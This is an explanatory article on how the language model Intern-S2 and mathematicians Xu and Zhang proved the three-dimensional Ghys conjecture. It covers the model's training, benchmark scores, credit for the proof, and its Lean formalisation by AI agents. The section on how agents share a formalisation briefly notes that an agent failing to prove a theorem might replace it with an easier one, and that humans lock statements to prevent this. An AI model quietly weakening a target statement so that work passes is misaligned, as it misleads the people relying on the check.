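Ghys proved the case d = 2. For d at least 3, Theorem 1.1 shows that X has the shape of a torus and that f is topologically conjugate to a matrix. This conjugacy ensures that each unstable leaf in the cover meets S exactly once, which the construction of θ requires. Theorem 1.3 uses θ and e to show that the stable direction field is holomorphic. The assumptions of Theorem 1.2 then hold, so the conjugacy is biholomorphic.

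## What Intern-S2 is and how it was prepared for research mathematics

Xu and Zhang worked with Intern-S2 (书生-S2, or Shusheng-S2, in Chinese), a large language model that Shanghai AI Laboratory developed for scientific work. They used an internal version, which was ready in August 2026, and the laboratory has described its training only in outline. In the same month the laboratory published a detailed technical report on a related model, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026). The two models may differ in size, training and mathematical ability, but the report is the best available account of how the laboratory trains a model to reason at length.

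### From olympiad problems to research

The laboratory started with competition problems. In 2025 the Chinese Mathematical Society's committee for school competitions added an AI test to the final of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad for the first time. According to 凤凰网科技, three Chinese models took part, under the same time limit and marking standard as the students. The laboratory's entry, Intern-S1, came first with 102 points, above the 78 a student needed for a gold medal.

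Gao and colleagues (2025) give the maximum score as 126 in *Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving*. Their entry was an agent, a model that works through many steps inside a larger program. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the working for a hard problem can exceed that limit. Their system therefore alternates between reasoning, summarising and checking, and keeps a compact record of the lemmas (intermediate results) it has proved.

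A second agent, InternGeometry, also keeps a memory of its earlier work, which lets it continue for more than 200 steps. According to *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it solved 44 of 50 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) of 2000 to 2024. The average gold medallist would have solved 40.9.

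Olympiad problems are still very different from research. Examiners already know a solution, and a well-prepared student can find one in a few hours, whereas nobody knew whether the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture was true when Xu's team started work on it.

### The published model

The main model in the technical report, Intern-S2-Preview-397B, has 397 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A smaller version has 35 billion.

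In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large amount of text. The laboratory trained the model this way on scientific documents, and also on pictures of whole pages. A separate program turns each picture into a sequence of features, and the model learns to predict the next feature from the earlier ones. The pictures preserve equations, tables and page layout that conversion to plain text can damage.

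The laboratory also prepared pages that mix text with cropped pictures of figures, tables and displayed equations. It kept a page only if the pictures made the text easier to predict. These pages came mainly from the life sciences, chemistry and materials science, so this part of the training was not aimed at mathematics.

The laboratory then trained the model on good examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For tasks that need explicit reasoning, it generated solutions with its older model Intern-S1-Pro and other open models and selected the best, which language models and human specialists then checked.

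### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

After fine-tuning, the model no longer had to imitate examples. It produced several answers to each problem, and an automatic checker gave each answer a reward. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = its own reward − the average reward of the other answers.

Suppose one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1/3. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the laboratory discards such problems during training.

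Some answers take far longer to generate than others. Each training batch needs 8,192 finished answers, and most of the processors would sit idle if they had to wait for the slowest answers. Once enough answers are finished, the laboratory pauses the rest, updates the model, and lets the new version continue them from where they stopped.

One answer can then contain text from several versions of the model. To correct for this, training weights each token by the ratio

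(its probability under the current model) / (its probability when the model generated it).

For example, if the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. The laboratory sets upper and lower limits on the ratio, and discards an answer if its oldest part was generated more than three updates ago.

Models also tend to write too much on easy problems. Penalising all long answers could stop a model from exploring hard problems, so the laboratory favours shorter answers only among the successful ones, and only on problems that the model already solves often. In a test on the 35-billion-parameter model, this method made answers much shorter while rewards stayed about the same.

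The maximum length of an answer in this stage was 65,536 tokens, or very roughly 50,000 English words. A research problem can easily need more working than that, in which case the model has to spread the work over many answers, with a harness to keep track of them.

### Training as an agent

The laboratory trained a second copy of the fine-tuned model to work inside harnesses. A harness determines which tools the model can use. Each task supplies a starting situation, a goal and an automatic check. The same task can run in different harnesses, including commercial ones such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so the model doesn't learn just one way of working.

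Many of the tasks came from seven public collections, which together hold about 215,000 programming and command-line tasks. The laboratory generated others from descriptions of everyday computer work. A session can involve many steps but gets only one reward at the end, which all the model's steps share. If a session succeeds despite faulty or repeated tool calls, training reduces or reverses the credit for those steps.

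Programming suits this kind of training because a computer can run and test the code. Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check automatically. The laboratory's published training results for this stage cover programming, command-line and general-purpose tasks, and do not show how well the skills transfer to a mathematical harness.

The laboratory ran the two kinds of reinforcement learning separately because they can interfere with each other. It then combined the reasoning expert and the agent expert into a single model by distillation. The combined model generates an answer, and the expert for that type of task assigns a probability to each token. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the combined model gives it only 0.3, training makes that token more likely. This gives the model feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gave it one reward for a whole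 answer.

### Published scores in mathematics

The main results in *Intern-S2-Preview* include one mathematics test, which uses 33 problems from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a competition for school students. The 397-billion-parameter model scored 91.57 per cent and ranked sixth of eight models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 97.06 per cent.

A harder test, *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is directly connected to the Ghys proof because Xu helped to write the test. It contains 245 problems that ask for a full proof, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying examinations. An automatic checker, trained on mathematicians' judgements, examines each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. The percentages below are averages over four attempts at each problem.

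| Model | Undergraduate | Doctoral qualifying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort setting | 64.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5, next setting down | 53.3 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 46.5 | 17.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 16.7 |

Kong and colleagues also asked the models to judge 888 proofs that other runs had produced. Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 95.2 per cent of the valid proofs but rejected only 38.7 per cent of the invalid ones. This is a serious weakness in a long search, where one false lemma can invalidate every result that depends on it. The stronger models did better, but even GPT-5.5 at its highest setting missed more than a quarter of the invalid proofs.

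These scores are for the small preview model, so they are weak evidence of how the internal version would perform. They do suggest how much the laboratory still had to improve its models in mid-2026 to produce one that could help with research.

### The internal version and Xu's part in it

The fullest public account of the internal version, in 雷峰网, gives neither the model's size nor any benchmark scores. The laboratory does not appear to have published a paper on the mathematical harness.

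For this version, the laboratory built research-level training material, including many hard problems from mathematical papers, and reliable ways to check the answers. It also says it solved several problems in reinforcement learning on long arguments, including the build-up of errors. A model has to find and correct its own mistakes in such arguments. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the time.

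Another new element was to train the model on solutions it found with the harness. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers fail. With a harness, it can sometimes reach a solution that it could not produce in a single answer. Training on these solutions lets the model solve more problems without the harness, and it can then use the harness to attempt harder ones. The laboratory reports that this worked on many difficult problems, but has not published the measurements.

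According to 雷峰网, Intern-S2 outperforms existing open models overall on benchmarks that include AdvancedMathBench, and beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on some measures. To lead the open models on both levels of AdvancedMathBench, it would need to pass DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose scores are at least twice those of the small preview model. It would need to score only about one point higher than the preview model to beat Gemini at doctoral level.

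Xu had noticed the laboratory's olympiad results, and he and the laboratory began working together on training in early 2026. He became a visiting scholar in March. Xu told 刘 that he advised on which training texts to use and which benchmarks to aim for. He and the laboratory also built the harness together. 黄 reports that Xu tried it on real research questions, pointed out where the model and the harness fell short, and so guided several rounds of improvement.

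The finished harness splits the parts of a problem again where necessary, and any part of the work can draw on everything that came before it. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system with a similar purpose and shows how mathematicians can step in between rounds. Its harness writes a readable account of where the work has stalled, and a mathematician replies with instructions or marks up the account directly. The harness then revises its plan and continues from the same point, keeping the earlier work.

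Xu dates the turning point to late July. By then the model seemed good enough to have a chance at something new, so the team tested the depth and breadth of its ideas on a wide range of mathematical problems. Xu found the system noticeably stronger. He then gave it the Ghys conjecture, and some of the key responses were very different from earlier ones. This is one expert's impression, and it does not distinguish improvements in the model from improvements in the harness. But Xu knew the problem well enough to recognise useful ideas about it, and a benchmark score could not have shown whether the model had any.

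### What the attempt with GPT-6 can show

Press accounts of Xie Junyi's failed attempt with GPT-6 leave out the prompts, the effort setting and the number of tries.

Any of these can change the outcome. In the table above, one step up in effort raised GPT-5.5's undergraduate score by 11 points. Extra search can have a larger effect. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that the small model SU-01 scored 21 points on the 2025 IMO problems when it answered directly, and 35, the gold-medal line, with additional search and self-correction.

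Giving a system more time can also help, though not always. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron model that won gold at the 2026 IMO with 30 points out of 42. Its developers left it running past the 4.5-hour limit, and it produced a new solution to Problem 6 after 8 hours and 25 minutes but made no further progress on Problem 3.

Even with identical settings, one failure would be weak evidence. If GPT-6 could prove the conjecture in one attempt out of five, a single attempt would still fail 80 per cent of the time. Only a run of at least 14 independent failures would have a probability below 5 per cent.

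Xie's attempt shows that the problem was not routine for GPT-6, since a specialist could not be sure of getting a proof just by asking for one. It was not routine for Intern-S2 either, since that model needed several rounds of guidance from Xu and Zhang.

A fair comparison would give both models the same harness, computing power and expert guidance, or give each the bare statement many times. Nobody has reported such a test on this conjecture. Running one now would be hard because Zhang's proof is online, so a model could find it by searching or may have learned it in training.

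## How the work was divided between the model and the mathematicians

When Xu first gave Intern-S2 the conjecture, it returned a 400-page report that was useful in parts but did not contain a proof. Over the following weeks, Xu and Zhang picked out the promising parts and had the model work on them further, until they could put together a complete argument. The published accounts agree on this outline but differ on where the ideas came from.

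### From the first attempts to the paper

Xu had earlier tried to prove the three-dimensional case with Avila. 雷峰网 reports that they never found a workable approach, and that Xu's later work with Zhang gave only partial results that were weakly related to the conjecture. Zhang writes that he and Xu were already considering the problem while they finished their paper on partially hyperbolic maps. Zhang had followed the conjecture since his doctorate, but according to 刘 he was still stuck on a few key points. By June 2026 he could prove it for maps with a bi-Lipschitz conjugacy, but not the three-dimensional case in general.

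Xu gave the conjecture to the improved system in late July, and 雷峰网 reports that the system reached its finished form in August. The model produced the 400 pages in its first round of reasoning.

It is not clear whether Zhang had joined by then. 黄 puts the report before Xu's invitation to Zhang. 刘 describes the invitation, and Zhang's questions to the model, before mentioning the report, but does not say that they came first. If 黄 is right, only Xu guided the first run. If Zhang's questions came first, the 400 pages may be a response to questions that already drew on years of specialist thought.

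At the laboratory, Zhang asked the model about the points where he was stuck. Liu does not say what they were, but they may have included the dense orbit that Ghys had to assume and the unknown regularity of the stable direction field.

The model then completed seven batches of work, each starting from the earlier results and the mathematicians' corrections. A graph of the problem and its subproblems grew from 15 nodes to 389. Zhang submitted the paper in September, so getting from Xu's late-July test to a written proof took at most about two months.

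### What the numbers measure

Each node in the graph is a problem, and edges connect it to the smaller problems the system split it into. Based on the finished proof, the problem of showing that the space has the shape of a torus could be split into two smaller ones, first finding good coordinates on the stable leaves and then showing that sliding extends to whole leaves. It is not public whether the model's graph contained these two problems.

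As 雷峰网 explains, the graph's edges do not record which earlier results the model used. Even a complete copy of the graph would therefore not show where an idea came from. Every part of the work could draw on everything before it, so a remark in one branch could lead to an argument in a distant branch without any edge between them.

The total output was about a thousand pages, the figure both 黄 and 刘 give. Yicai Global wrote "thousands of pages" in English, but this is probably a mistranslation, since the Chinese phrase in 雷峰网, 上千页, means a thousand pages or somewhat more.

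By comparison, Zhang's paper is about 18 pages long. The proof, which contains 13 lemmas, takes up about 12 of them, so the model produced roughly 80 pages for each page of proof. This ratio does not measure how often the model was wrong, because the unused pages may contain false arguments, correct arguments that led nowhere, repeated attempts at one problem, or long versions of steps that take a few lines in the paper.

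雷峰网 also reports that the model generated dozens of entirely new lines of argument. There is no published list of them, so nobody outside the team can check how many were new to mathematics or how many were good.

### Three kinds of account

The laboratory's publicity, the interviews and Zhang's own declaration in the paper divide the work in different ways.

| Account | What the model did | What people did |
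|---|---|---|
| 雷峰网, on the announcement | Split up the problem, tried many branches, guessed at approaches and did the long derivations | Chose the direction, rejected dead ends and gave hints based on intuition |
| 盛, on the announcement | Did the long derivations | Set the direction and picked out the ideas that worked |
| Zhang, interviewed by 刘 | Offered ideas from a field he did not know well, some of them useful | Filtered the ideas and gave further prompts |
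| Zhang, in the paper | Helped to develop ideas and arguments over several rounds of dialogue | Checked every argument and took responsibility |

Sheng's account could describe a model used only for advanced calculations. Zhang's declaration gives it a larger role, in ideas as well as derivations. He writes that he used it "to assist in developing the mathematical ideas and arguments presented in this paper".

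The declaration is the best evidence of the four, because Zhang did the work and signed the description. He had reason to overstate the model's role, because he was the laboratory's guest and thanks it for its support, but also reason to understate it, because a larger role for the model leaves less credit for him. The declaration is also very short. Zhang does not say which ideas the model helped with, and "assist" could mean suggesting an idea or working out the details of one he already had.

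### Authorship and credit

Zhang is the paper's only author. He states that he independently verified all the mathematical arguments and that he takes full responsibility for the manuscript, a responsibility that a model cannot take.

In the acknowledgements, Zhang thanks Xu for continued discussions of the question and for making possible the stay at the laboratory, "when the main ideas of this work took shape". This dates the main ideas to a period when Zhang was working with both the model and Xu, so the remark does not show how much each influenced those ideas.

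Xie Junyi, who had tried the problem with GPT-6, commented on the problem and the first version of the paper. The mathematician Danijela Damjanović gave encouragement and suggestions. Zhang thanks eight more people for discussions, including Zhao Haiteng of the laboratory and Keiji Oguiso, who wrote the study of non-standard tori with Catanese and Peternell. He also thanks the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, and the team that develops the model.

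The press divided the credit differently. The laboratory announced a proof by "Xu Disheng's team", and 凤凰网科技, 盛 and Yicai Global do not mention Zhang. 雷峰网 credits Zhang and Xu together with spotting the key openings in the model's first report.

In mathematics, someone who supplies an essential idea for a proof normally becomes a co-author, so Zhang's sole authorship suggests that Xu contributed less to the final argument than the phrase "Xu's team" implies. This evidence is weak, because senior mathematicians sometimes leave a paper to a younger colleague, and 刘's article does not explain the choice. Much of what Xu did, such as helping to build the harness and choosing this problem for it, would also not appear in a proof.

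### Whether the model solved the problem

It can be argued that the model solved the conjecture with help from people. Xu, Avila and Zhang are specialists who had worked for years without finding a proof. Working with the model, Zhang had one within about two months, and he acknowledges that it helped with the ideas themselves.

However, other things changed at the same time. Zhang had recently finished the June paper on maps with a bi-Lipschitz conjugacy, and he then went to the laboratory to work on the remaining problem in close contact with Xu. A specialist with a recent partial result and time to concentrate might have made progress without any model, so the speed of the work is only moderate evidence that the model was important.

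The mathematicians also contributed by choosing which directions to pursue between batches. Suppose that each of seven rounds had offered ten directions, only one of which led to a proof. Someone choosing at random would get all seven right once in ten million tries. The actual odds must have been better, because several directions may work and a team can return to one it has dropped. Still, the mathematicians used their knowledge of the problem to guide the search in every round. They could only choose from the available directions, many of which the model had produced.

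Zhang took much of the topological argument from Ghys, so some of the proof came from neither the model nor the team. If the model solved the problem, it did so with a large part of the approach already worked out.

The strongest evidence against the view that Intern-S2 found the proof alone is how the search ended. According to 刘, the team slowly developed a method for the key difficulties over several rounds of filtering and prompting, and finally pieced together a complete chain of proof. If Intern-S2 had ever produced a complete and correct proof, the laboratory would have had good reason to announce it, but it described a collaboration in which neither side worked out the proof alone.

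### The well-read assistant

On the weak reading, Intern-S2 helped Zhang by drawing on the literature of several fields to suggest the right tools. Zhang's comments partly support this. He told 刘 that a model's advantage over a person is its broader knowledge across fields, and that Intern-S2 had offered many viewpoints and approaches from differential geometry that he did not know well.

The invariant connection was plausibly among them. Connections and curvature belong to differential geometry, and they allowed Zhang to remove the requirement of a dense orbit from Ghys's theorem. But researchers in dynamics, including Feres and Kanai, had used invariant connections before, so Zhang or Xu could have known the idea already. The estimate for the stable direction field is another candidate, because mean-square estimates of antiholomorphic derivatives are common in complex geometry. Neither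 Zhang's paper nor the press accounts attribute any step to the model.

The model seems to have done more than recommend tools. It worked through hundreds of subproblems, and Zhang credits it with help on the arguments as well as the ideas. Someone, or the model, also had to do a lot of mathematics to get from knowing that connections exist to finding one that proves this theorem.

The record best fits a division in which the model proposed approaches and worked out many arguments, while mathematicians with long experience of the problem decided which to keep and joined them into a proof. The model may have done anywhere from a little to most of the decisive thinking.

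### What the missing records would settle

Zhang's paper links to the Lean code and to the agent that helped produce it, but not to his conversations with Intern-S2. 雷峰网, which gives the fullest account of the search, includes a picture of the graph but no prompts, transcripts or computing costs.

Dated transcripts would be the most useful of these. The proof has a few distinctive ideas that a reader could search for:

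- the invariant connection
- the volume argument that makes its curvature vanish
- the approximation of the stable field by smooth fields
- the splitting of lattice translations into stable and unstable parts

For each one, the reader could see whether it first appeared in a person's message or in the model's output. The prompts matter as much as the answers. Asking whether Ghys's theorem holds without a dense orbit leaves the method open, but asking whether the tangent directions, taken modulo the unstable ones, have an invariant connection gives away much of the first part of the proof. If the model proposed the connection in answer to the open question, it supplied the idea in that exchange, but if Zhang asked the specific question, the model at most helped to carry out his plan.

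With the transcripts, readers could also count how many of the 389 subproblems the model solved correctly and how often people had to find its errors. These counts would show how much expertise a user needs. A mathematician new to a field could benefit from the model if it catches its own mistakes, but if it relies on someone like Zhang to catch them, it is mainly useful to experts.

Knowing the computing costs would show who could afford to repeat such a search, since most mathematics departments could pay a few hundred dollars for a run but not millions. It would also help in judging the attempt with GPT-6, which may have used far less computing power.

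Even complete records would leave out in-person conversations and what people thought about away from the computer. An idea that first appears in one of Zhang's prompts might have come from Xu, from Oguiso, or from an earlier answer by the model that Zhang had kept thinking about.

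## How the proof was checked in Lean

Zhang checked every argument in the paper himself. A team at Peking University, led by Dong Bin and Liu Ruochuan, also had a computer check the results. The team translated them into Lean, a formal language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a program can verify each logical step. This kind of translation is called formalisation.

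### From a definition to an accepted proof

A formalisation starts with definitions. For example, we can define "n is even" to mean that n = k + k for some whole number k. We can then use this definition to state formally that if m and n are even, so is m + n.

In Lean, the proof of such a statement is an expression called a proof term. Here the term works like a small program that takes a number a with m = a + a and a number b with n = b + b. It returns the number a + b and a proof that m + n = (a + b) + (a + b).

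Programming languages assign expressions types such as "whole number" or "text". Lean also treats each mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. A computer can therefore check a proof mechanically by checking that the expression has the right type. If our term returned a instead of a + b, it would need a proof that m + n = a + a. This is false in general, so Lean would reject the term.

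People and AI agents usually write short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and Lean builds the proof term from them. A small program called the kernel then checks the term. The commands and the agents don't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any faulty term they produce. *Paper2Lean* (2026) notes that later formal work can reuse results that the kernel has accepted. Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, consists of such results.

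A Lean proof can still rest on unproved assumptions, because an author can declare an axiom or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any left by "sorry". Most proofs need only three standard axioms, which are part of ordinary mathematics.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this list matters. The security company found an operation on text for which Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave a non-empty one. A proof that used both results could show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof relied on compiled code that the kernel does not check, so the kernel was not at fault. This reliance appeared in the list as a fourth axiom. Lean's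 developers have since fixed the bug.

### Why people must read the statement

A Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a statement can pass this check without meaning what its author thinks it means.

The definition of an Anosov map gives an example. For the unstable directions, it requires

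‖(Dfᵏ restricted to Eᵘ(x))⁻¹‖ < 1.

Suppose someone leaves out the inverse and writes

‖Dfᵏ restricted to Eᵘ(x)‖ < 1.

Lean would accept this formula as part of a definition, but the formula now requires the map to shrink both the stable and the unstable directions at every point. That is impossible because the map cannot change the total volume of the space.

No map would satisfy the faulty definition, so any claim about all maps that satisfy it would be true, because there could be no counterexample. Lean would accept a proof that such maps exist only on complex tori, but it would also accept a proof that they exist only on spheres, and neither proof would establish anything about actual Anosov maps.

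Some differences from the textbook are harmless. Lean's *Anosov–Bowen shadowing lemma* formalises a theorem about approximate orbits of maps that stretch and shrink. Its definition leaves out the usual condition that the stable and unstable directions vary continuously, because the proof does not use it. The theorem therefore covers every textbook case and possibly more. Only someone who knows the mathematics can tell whether a change is harmless or makes a theorem trivial.

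For Theorem A, people need to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, such as those of a compact complex manifold, an Anosov map and a complex torus. They do not have to read the rest of the formalisation, because if an agent misstates a lemma, the kernel will reject any later step that uses it to prove something it does not imply.

### What the Peking University team checked

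The team used SHEAF, an open-source AI agent it had built to turn written mathematics into Lean code. Zhang reports that the team formalised Theorem A and Theorems 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, from which it follows. The team also formalised the results of Ghys that Zhang relies on for the surface case, the holomorphic unstable field and the last steps of the topological argument. An error in any of these results could have undermined the new proof.

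Jiang Jiedong and Wu Bin did the work. They told 黄 that it took about five days, with up to 100 agents running at once, and produced about 550,000 lines of Lean. All four theorems passed the check.

Jiang and Wu also did the human check of the final theorem, and according to 黄, experts confirmed that the formal statements match those in the paper. Zhang thanks Jiang for discussions of the problem, so Jiang was probably well placed to understand the statement, but was not a complete outsider. The code is public, so other specialists can compare the statements themselves.

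The proof also uses results that are not by Ghys, including the Franks–Manning theorem, the Bochner–Montgomery theorem and the theorem that a compact manifold with the homotopy type of a torus is homeomorphic to one. Zhang's note on the formalisation does not mention these, so it is unclear whether the team proved them in Lean, assumed them or avoided using them. Lean's list of axioms would show any that the team assumed as axioms. If the team had instead added one as an extra condition in Theorem A, the formal statement would no longer match the paper's. All three theorems have been established for decades, so the answer affects how much of the argument Lean has checked but gives no reason to doubt the result.

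A formal proof may also differ from the written one. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that when the same team formalised a proof of Anderson's conjecture, a problem in algebra, its agent filled in arguments that the written proof had left out. A successful check therefore establishes that the theorems are true, but not that every sentence of the paper is correct. Having all four main theorems in Lean limits how far the two proofs can differ, because each of the paper's three main steps has its own formal proof.

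### How agents can share a formalisation

Neither Zhang nor 黄 explains how SHEAF divides its work. The team's earlier agent, which formalised the proof of Anderson's conjecture, gives some idea of its approach. frenzymath's *Archon*, published under the name the team uses for its code, describes three stages:

1. Agents translate the definitions and statements into Lean, with "sorry" in place of each proof.
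2. Other agents replace each "sorry" with a proof that Lean accepts.
3. The agents tidy the code and extract lemmas that could be useful elsewhere.

A planning agent directs the work and keeps an outline in ordinary mathematical language. After each round, a review agent records what succeeded and what failed, for use in later rounds. Mathematicians can also list statements that no agent may change, because an agent that failed to prove a theorem might otherwise replace it with an easier one.

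Fixing the statements early lets many agents work in parallel. One agent can use Theorem 1.1 to prove Theorem A while another is still proving Theorem 1.1. Zhang's paper suits this arrangement because Theorem 1.2 does not depend on how Theorem 1.1 is proved.

*M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from a different group at Peking University that adds a strict rule for edits. Once the statements compile, the system keeps a change to a file only if it reduces the number of errors, or leaves that number the same and reduces the number of missing proofs. An agent can then try many bad ideas without damaging what already works. SHEAF may work differently from both systems, but a project with up to 100 agents has to solve the same problem of keeping their work compatible.

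### Why an 18-page paper needs so much code

The formalisation has about 31,000 lines of Lean for each page of Zhang's paper. Much of the difference in length comes from steps that specialists do not need spelled out. For example, Zhang needs a single radius r such that the coordinate on each stable leaf works within distance r of every point of X. He proves in one sentence that it exists, using compactness and the inverse function theorem with parameters.

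The Lean proof first requires an exact definition of what it means for the leaves to vary continuously. It then requires a proof of a version of the inverse function theorem that covers a whole family of maps and gives a radius near each point. Separate formal proofs are needed to show that compactness reduces these to finitely many radii and that the smallest one works everywhere.

The paper also builds on a large body of earlier mathematics. Even the existence of stable leaves is a theorem, because the stable directions are at first known only to vary continuously. The proof uses line bundles, connections, curvature, integration on manifolds, weak derivatives and universal covers. A formalisation has to supply whatever the proof needs from these subjects that Mathlib lacks. The formal version of the shadowing lemma mentioned above is set in ordinary Euclidean space because Mathlib did not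 yet have the necessary tools for smooth manifolds and their tangent directions.

Other formalisations show how much the amount of code depends on the source. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* covers a reference work that builds modern algebraic geometry from its foundations, while Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* covers a research proof that uses much other mathematics.

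| Formalisation | Pages of source | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly analysis textbooks, by Wang and colleagues | 479 | 153,853 | 320 |
| The Stacks Project, by Axiom | about 7,500 | about 16 million | 2,100 |
| Zhang's paper, by the SHEAF team | 18 | about 550,000 | 31,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, by Anthropic | 129 | 13 million | 101,000 |

The last column is a rough guide, partly because the Fermat formalisation follows a simplified version of the 129-page proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. The pattern still makes sense, because a textbook proves most of what it uses, so its own pages account for most of the code. A research paper can cite a long theorem in one line, and formalising that line may mean proving the entire theorem. Coding style also affects the totals, since people who only want to verify one result have little reason to make the code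 short or reusable.

### Comparison with Fermat's Last Theorem

The SHEAF team's formalisation of Zhang's paper was fast and large, but not exceptional for 2026 when compared with that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's AI model Claude formalised that theorem in 11 days, with dozens of agents working together. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and is about 24 times as long as the SHEAF team's code. It is also more than five times the size of Mathlib, which means the SHEAF team's code is more than a fifth the size of that library.

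The amount of code per day is weak evidence of which system is better, because the two projects had different mathematics to build and 黄 does not report how much computing power SHEAF used. Anthropic's agents produced about six billion tokens of output.

The statement in the Fermat project was much easier to check. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the line that states this goal. Mathlib already contained a statement of the theorem, so a program could confirm that the two matched. Anyone who knows basic algebra can also understand what the theorem claims, which makes checking easier.

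The statement of Theorem A depends on definitions from complex geometry and dynamics, and an error in one of them could change the theorem's meaning, as the missing inverse does. Jiang and Wu's comparison of the formal statement with the paper was therefore a more important part of the check than it was for Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one self-explanatory line.

### Correctness and credit

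No one disputes that the theorem is correct. Lean's kernel has accepted the proofs, and people who know the subject have compared the Lean statements with the paper.

黄 goes further and presents the successful check as confirmation of Intern-S2's unique value in the research. The check cannot confirm this, because SHEAF's agents formalised the theorems in Zhang's paper, and the kernel would have accepted the same code whether Zhang or Intern-S2 had found the ideas.

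## How large a step it is, and whether it is a first for China

Theorem A covers more than the three-dimensional case that the laboratory announced, because codimension-one maps exist in every complex dimension from two upward. In dimension four, for example, the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) gives a codimension-one map on (C/Z[i])⁴, because one of its eigenvalues is about 1.928 and the other three have modulus below 1.

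The conjecture remains open when both sets of directions have complex dimension two or more, which first happens in dimension four. If we count a map and its inverse as one case, codimension one accounts for one of the two possible splits in dimension four, one of three in dimension six and one of five in dimension ten.

The open cases include even spaces shaped like a torus. Zhang asks whether a torus with a non-standard complex structure can carry a holomorphic Anosov map, and expects that it cannot. Theorem 1.2 confirms this if both direction fields are holomorphic, and Zhang's June paper does so if the conjugacy to a matrix is bi-Lipschitz. Nobody has shown that either condition always holds. It is also unknown whether the space must be an infra-nilmanifold.

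### A four-dimensional space that is not a torus

By Theorem 1.1, the space has the shape of a torus. This conclusion is false in higher codimension, where Cantat's quotient of T × T, described in the first section, is a counterexample. The quotient identifies (a, b) with (a + τ, −b). In the universal cover, this gives a symmetry J that shifts a by (1/2, 1/2) and reverses the sign of b.

Let γ be a nonzero lattice vector. If we move b by γ and then apply J, the second coordinate becomes −b − γ. In the other order, it becomes −b + γ, so the two symmetries do not commute. The symmetries that roll space up into a torus all commute, so this quotient cannot be a torus.

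The proof excludes symmetries like J in codimension one. There, each symmetry acts on the unstable leaves by a map z → cz + d without fixed points, and such a map must be a translation.

In Cantat's example, two complex numbers are needed to label an unstable leaf. We can use p = a₁ − 1.618a₂ and q = b₁ − 1.618b₂, which are constant along the unstable leaves. J then acts by

(p, q) → (p − 0.309, −q).

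In two dimensions, a symmetry can shift one coordinate, p, while reversing the other. Such a symmetry fixes no leaf, because p always changes, but it is not a translation.

This obstacle is fairly mild. T × T is a complex torus that covers the quotient twice, the Anosov map lifts to it, and both direction fields are holomorphic. A more general proof could handle such spaces by passing to a finite cover first.

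### A six-dimensional map with non-holomorphic directions

Zhang's own example is more troublesome, because no finite cover of the space is a torus. Zhang adapts an Anosov map that Armand Borel and Stephen Smale found on a nilmanifold of real dimension six. He takes two copies of the group C³ from the first section, with coordinates (x, y, z) and (a, b, c). The product of two elements has third coordinate z + z′ + x̄y′ in the first copy and c + c′ + āb′ in the second.

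Let λ = 2 + √3, which is about 3.732, and define

F(x, y, z, a, b, c) = (λ²x, λ⁻¹y, λz, λ⁻²a, λb, λ⁻¹c).

F respects the multiplication because it multiplies x̄y′ by λ² · λ⁻¹ = λ, the same factor as z, and āb′ by λ⁻² · λ = λ⁻¹, the same factor as c. It stretches the x direction by a factor of 13.93 and the z and b directions by 3.73, and shrinks the a direction by a factor of 0.072 and the y and c directions by 0.268.

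The construction needs two copies of C³. F multiplies volume in the first copy by λ⁴, or about 194, at every step, which would be impossible on a compact space if F did not shrink volume in the second copy by the same factor.

Both copies are also necessary for the lattice. Its coordinates are numbers m + n√3, where m and n are Gaussian integers. Nonzero numbers of this form come arbitrarily close to zero, so they do not form a lattice in C. Zhang therefore pairs each number in the first copy with its partner m − n√3 in the second. For example, 1 + √3 gives the pair (2.732, −0.732). Multiplying the first number by λ and the second by λ⁻¹ gives (10.196, −0.196), which is the pair for 5 + 3√3. The result is always another such pair because the partner of λ is 2 − √3, which equals λ⁻¹. So F preserves the lattice and gives an Anosov map on the quotient.

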